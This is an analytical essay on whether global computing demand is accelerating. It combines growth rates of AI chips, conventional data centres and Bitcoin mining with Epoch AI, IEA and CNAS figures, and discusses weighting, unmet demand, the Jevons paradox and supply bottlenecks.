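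If computing demand grows faster than price-performance, people must spend more on it, and if it grows faster than energy efficiency, electricity use must rise. This is the best defence of the comparison in the 2022 paper, which is about carbon emissions. Moore's law is a familiar stand-in for how fast hardware improves, so if demand grows much faster than Moore's law, better hardware alone can't hold down cost or energy use.

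According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year. Epoch AI also found that the power draw of each GPU grows by only a few per cent a year, so nearly all of the increase comes from using more GPUs. If training runs also get 1.5 times as long each year, the energy per run triples annually. Since compute grows 4.2-fold a year, this would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year, far too little to offset the growth in compute.

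For series that grow at a rate closer to 1.41, Moore's law is the wrong threshold for judging whether electricity use rises. If computing grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, it grows more slowly than Moore's law, but electricity use still rises by about 3% a year if efficiency improves by a factor of 1.31. The argument doesn't apply to mining, because miners tend to use more efficient machines to make more guesses with the same electricity.

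A series can outpace Moore's law while growing at a constant rate, so outpacing it is not evidence of acceleration. A widening gap doesn't show that demand has sped up either, since chips may be improving more slowly. Suppose demand grows by a factor of 1.5 every year. If each chip improves by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips needed grows by about 6% a year. If chips improved only as fast as TSMC's planned gains in density, about 6% a year, the number needed would grow by more than 40% a year. Orders to chip factories and power companies would accelerate, although demand for computation was growing at the same rate.

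## How to combine the series into a total

Total computing demand can accelerate even if no part of it does, because the fastest-growing parts make up an increasing share of the total. This is the soundest version of the 2022 paper's argument. Whether it applies to 2025 and 2026 depends on the weights given to AI and cryptomining, and reasonable weights give different answers.

### The growth of a sum

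Let total computing X be the sum of several parts xᵢ. Part i has a continuous growth rate gᵢ and a share sᵢ = xᵢ/X of the total. In a short time dt it grows by gᵢxᵢdt. Adding up these increases and dividing by X gives the growth rate of the total:

g = Σ sᵢgᵢ

where Σ means a sum over all the parts. The total's growth rate is therefore the average of the parts' rates, weighted by their shares.

The shares also change. A part that grows faster than the total gains share, at a rate of sᵢ(gᵢ − g) a year. So g changes both because the shares shift and because the parts' own rates change:

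change in g = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − g)gᵢ + Σ sᵢ × (change in gᵢ)

Since g is the average of the gᵢ, the terms sᵢ(gᵢ − g) add up to zero. Subtracting g times that sum changes nothing and turns Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − g)gᵢ into Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − g)², the variance of the growth rates. Hence:

change in g = share-weighted variance of the rates + average change in the rates

If every part grows at a constant rate, the total's growth must accelerate unless all the rates are equal, because the variance of the parts' growth rates can't be negative. Even a shrinking part has this effect, because it holds the total back less each year. The total's growth can slow only if the growth of at least one part slows.

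Suppose there are 100 units of general computing, growing by 25% a year, and one unit of AI computing, growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | General | AI | Total | Growth of total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 125 | 2.5 | 128 | 26% | 2% |
| 2 | 156 | 6.3 | 163 | 27% | 4% |
| 3 | 195 | 16 | 211 | 30% | 7% |
| 4 | 244 | 39 | 283 | 34% | 14% |
| 5 | 305 | 98 | 403 | 42% | 24% |
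| 6 | 381 | 244 | 626 | 55% | 39% |
| 7 | 477 | 610 | 1,087 | 74% | 56% |

On a logarithmic chart, both parts are straight lines and the total bends upward. The bend is hard to see at first because the total's growth rate rises by only about one percentage point between the first and second years, far too little to detect in real data on data centres. The growth rate rises fastest around year 7, when the two parts are about equal, and eventually levels off just below AI's 150%.

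The total's growth slows again some time after AI's does. If AI's growth factor falls by 0.25 a year from year 7, reaching 1.25 in year 11, the total grows by 64%, 65%, 57%, 43% and 25% in those five years. Its growth rate keeps rising for the first two years of AI's slowdown. Part of the total can also disappear, as Ethereum mining did. If all AI computing stopped at the end of year 6, the total would be 24% smaller a year later and would then grow by 25% a year.

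For two parts, the variance is s(1 − s)D², where s is the fast part's share of the total and D is the gap between the two growth rates. If the fast part's rate falls by k a year and the slow part's stays constant, growth in the total accelerates as long as the slow part's share is above k/D².

### The stock of AI chips

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A total should instead use the stock, which is the combined computing power of all the chips sold so far. The stock's growth rate in a given year is that year's sales divided by the stock at the start of the year. The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents, and extends them to 2026 assuming growth of 2.5-fold a year.

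| Year to September | Sold in the year | Stock at the end | Growth factor of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.8 | 1.0 | – |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 11.6 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| 2026 (extended) | 29 | 45 | 2.7 |

The factor of 4.8 is too high because Epoch AI counted several chip makers only from 2024. For Nvidia and Google alone, the factor is 4.0. The factor of 2.7 is close to the 2.6-fold yearly growth in AI computing capacity reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

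The stock is thus growing very fast but by a smaller factor each year, and that factor will approach 2.5 if sales stay on trend. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. Google's supplier Broadcom doubled its shipments of Google's chips in one quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. This isn't evidence that growth is accelerating, because the new figure is about 2.5 times that of a year earlier, in line with the trend.

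Growth in total computing can accelerate even when growth in AI chips slows. The continuous growth rate of the AI chip stock fell from about 1.2 to 1.0, so k is 0.2. If other computing grows by 25% a year, D is about 0.88 and k/D² is about 0.26. Growth in the total of these two parts would then still be accelerating if other computing had more than about a quarter of the weight.

These are estimates of capacity, with wide margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, and the top of its typical 90% range is about twice the bottom. It counts chips when they are delivered. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

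### Training models and running them

The final training run of a large model is the best-documented kind of AI computing, but it accounts for very little of the total. Assuming a three-month delay before chips enter use, an average of about 10 million H100-equivalents were running during 2025. At 33% utilisation, they would have performed about 10²⁹ operations over the year. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 0.5% of that.

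The leading developers together use less than half of the world's AI computing for all purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the chips running at the end of 2025 at 10–15%. Later estimates from Epoch AI for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 38% of the world total of 16 million. These estimates are very uncertain because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. The range for Google DeepMind alone is 1.0 to 2.5 million. Smaller developers, openly available models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media probably use much of the rest.

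The computing power used to run models for customers seems to be growing faster than that used for research and training. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. About half of it went to research and training that year, a smaller share than in 2024. If the 2024 share was 60%, computing for research and training grew 3.3-fold and computing for running models grew fivefold.

The number of tokens that models process has been growing even faster, but it isn't a direct measure of computing because the number of operations per token changes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports growth in tokens of about tenfold a year, both at Google and in an estimate for all providers. The world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold a year. Smaller and more efficient models need fewer operations per token, while AI agents send much longer texts, which need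 more. Nobody can test this part of computing for acceleration without a count of the operations.

### Choosing the weights

Adding the series together requires a common unit, and operations don't provide one. If a Bitcoin hash counts as 3,000 simple operations and an H100 does 10¹⁵ operations per second, then Bitcoin miners did 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations per second in November 2026, while 45 million H100-equivalents could do 4.5 × 10²². By this count, AI makes up about 1% of the total, and the world's computing fell by 7% in a year because Bitcoin's hash rate fell. This result is meaningless because a step in a mining chip does far less than a multiplication in an AI chip.

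Statisticians who measure a country's output also have to combine things counted in different units, such as apples and haircuts. They measure the growth of each in its own unit, then weight each growth rate by what people spend on that item. For computing, the weights could be shares of spending or of electricity use.

AI's share of data-centre electricity can be calculated from the IEA's projections for 2025 to 2030, in which use at AI-focused sites triples and the total rises from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the agency, puts the rise at conventional sites at 40%. Together, these figures imply that AI-focused sites used about 35% of the total in 2025. Their use grew by 50% that year, so their share in 2024 was about 27%.

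The next table combines these shares with separate growth rates for each part. AI computing grows 3-fold in 2025 and 2.7-fold in 2026. Bitcoin's hash rate rises by 45% and then falls by 8%. Conventional data centres are assumed to grow by 25% in both years, based on their growth in the 2010s.

| Weights | Total growth in 2025 | Total growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, with 3,000 per hash | 46% | −7% |
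| Data-centre electricity, new shares each year | 73% | 76% |
| Data-centre electricity, starting from 2024 shares only | 73% | 94% |
| Electricity of data centres and Bitcoin, new shares each year | 66% | 54% |

For data centres alone, the growth rate rises by three percentage points, which is well within the error of the inputs. It rises much more if the calculation starts from the 2024 shares and AI's weight then grows as fast as its computing. Updating the shares from new electricity figures gives AI less weight, because its electricity use grows more slowly than its computing. Including Bitcoin turns the slight acceleration into a slowdown, because mining has about a quarter of the weight and its hash rate fell.

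When the series are weighted by dollars, mining has almost no weight. Miners' income in November 2026 ran at $9.9 billion a year, about 1.5% of the yearly rate of cloud spending. AI has more weight than it does when the series are weighted by electricity. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, reports that five large companies plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI. If AI and conventional computing each had half the weight, total growth in 2026 would be 98%.

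Nobody has published matching dollar shares for 2025, so that figure can't show acceleration. With AI's growth factor falling from 3 to 2.7, acceleration would require AI's share of spending to rise by more than about a fifth, for example from 40% to over 48%. That is plausible, since spending on AI chips rose 1.6-fold in 2025.

### Whether sales understate demand

All these series measure the computing that people obtained, so they leave out unmet demand, the additional computing that people wanted at the going price but could not get. CNAS collects many statements that such demand exists. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the company "supply constrained". In November 2025, the head of TSMC said demand was about three times what the company could produce. The TSMC factory lines that make the most advanced AI chips ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% late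 in the year.

However, orders can exaggerate demand. According to CNAS, customers ordered the same chips twice during the chip shortage after the pandemic to be sure of getting them. Manufacturers expanded, then lost money when the extra demand turned out not to exist. TSMC's chief executive has said he is nervous about whether AI demand is real.

Rental prices are better evidence, because renters pay them. SemiAnalysis' figures show that H100 rents rose 38% in five months, and Epoch AI estimates that GPU rents had risen about 30% in 2026 by May. CNAS notes that an H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than several years earlier. Sarı's index shows a smaller rise for older chips as a group.

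Price elasticity gives a rough idea of how much demand the higher rents held back. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity just above one for language models. If that value also applied to chip rentals, renters would have wanted about 38% more computing in March 2026 at the previous October's price.

An elasticity of one also means that price changes don't affect total spending, so growth in spending shows how fast demand in the economist's sense (people's willingness to buy at a given price) is growing. Growth in cloud spending rose from 28% to 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Even allowing for double counting, this suggests that demand for computing accelerated while growth in the stock of AI chips slowed. The main weakness is that the elasticity is a preliminary, short-run estimate for one kind of service.

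A shortage also limits what the growth-of-a-sum formula can predict. The formula takes each part's growth rate as given, but when chip factories are full, one buyer's growth comes at the expense of another's. If two developers have 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple it every year, while everyone else's grows 2.75-fold, the total triples in the first year and grows 3.4-fold in the fifth. Epoch AI instead considers a total that only triples each year. The two developers would then use about 80% of it within five years, and after that they could grow only slightly faster than the total.

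Part of AI's growth displaces growth in other computing. AI servers have taken so much of the memory chip supply that industry analysts cited by CNAS expect the personal computer market to shrink by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, an effect now called the Jevons paradox. Suppose computing becomes 1% more efficient and its price falls by 1% as a result. If the price elasticity is ε, people use ε% more computing, so electricity use changes by about (ε − 1)%. It rises only if ε is above one. The estimate is just above one, so the extra use would cancel almost all of the saving or perhaps slightly exceed it.

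But better energy efficiency alone doesn't cut the price of AI computing by that much, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI lists an Nvidia B300 chip at about $43,000, with a power draw of up to 1,400 watts. A data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips do. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $1,200 a year for each chip, while the chip costs $8,600 a year if it lasts five years. Using 1% less electricity for the same work would cut the combined cost by about 0.12%. People would compute about 0.12% more, so electricity use would still fall by almost 0.9%.

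Jevons' argument works better for new generations of chips, which also do more computing per dollar. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that leading chips get about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but that watts per dollar spent on chips have stayed roughly flat. Electricity use therefore tends to follow spending. With an elasticity of one, cheaper computing wouldn't change spending, so it wouldn't change electricity use either. But spending on AI chips rose 1.6-fold in 2025, so lower prices can't explain most of the growth in electricity use. Better models and new uses probably explain more.

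Efficiency and new uses are hard to separate, though. Epoch AI notes that efficiency gains make more uses affordable, which raises demand, but also allow small models to replace large ones, which lowers it. An elasticity measured over a few months misses most of the new uses, so the long-run value may well be higher.

Even a high elasticity doesn't imply acceleration. If the price falls by the same percentage every year and ε stays constant, lower prices raise demand by the same percentage each year. The Jevons paradox can explain why efficiency doesn't reduce electricity use, but growth speeds up only if prices fall faster or buyers become more responsive to them.

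### The case for a slowdown

*Power.* Electricity supply was the most common limit on AI computing in 2024 and 2025, according to CNAS. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines among the bottlenecks. The IEA expects data-centre electricity use to grow more slowly. By the growth-of-a-sum formula, if AI-focused and conventional sites had both kept their 2025 growth rates, overall growth would have risen from 17% to about 20% in 2026, solely because AI-focused sites had a larger share of the total. At the average rates the IEA projects for the two kinds of site up to 2030, overall growth would instead be about 13%.

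By 2026 the chips themselves had become the tightest limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and takes three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and new factories take years to build. The head of SK Hynix, one of the three main producers, has said the shortage could last until 2030.

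For a while, AI companies could get around such limits by outbidding other industries for existing output, but they have little room left to do so. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its most advanced chip packaging in 2025, measured by value, so their supply can now grow only about as fast as total output. But bottlenecks ease when companies invest. Packaging was the main limit in 2023 but had become much less severe by 2026, and TSMC expects packaging supply to meet demand in 2027.

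Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that combined investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or find outside investors to keep investment growing faster than their earnings.

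Computing power would keep growing for years even if spending on AI chips stopped rising. If spending stayed at its level in the year to September 2026 while the computing power bought per dollar kept improving 1.49-fold a year, yearly sales of AI computing power would grow 1.49-fold instead of 2.5-fold. The stock of AI computing power would still roughly double in the following year and grow 1.7-fold in the year after that. But total growth would slow sharply, to about 53% in the first year if AI had 40% of the weight and the rest of computing grew by 25%, compared with the 76% calculated for data centres in 2026.
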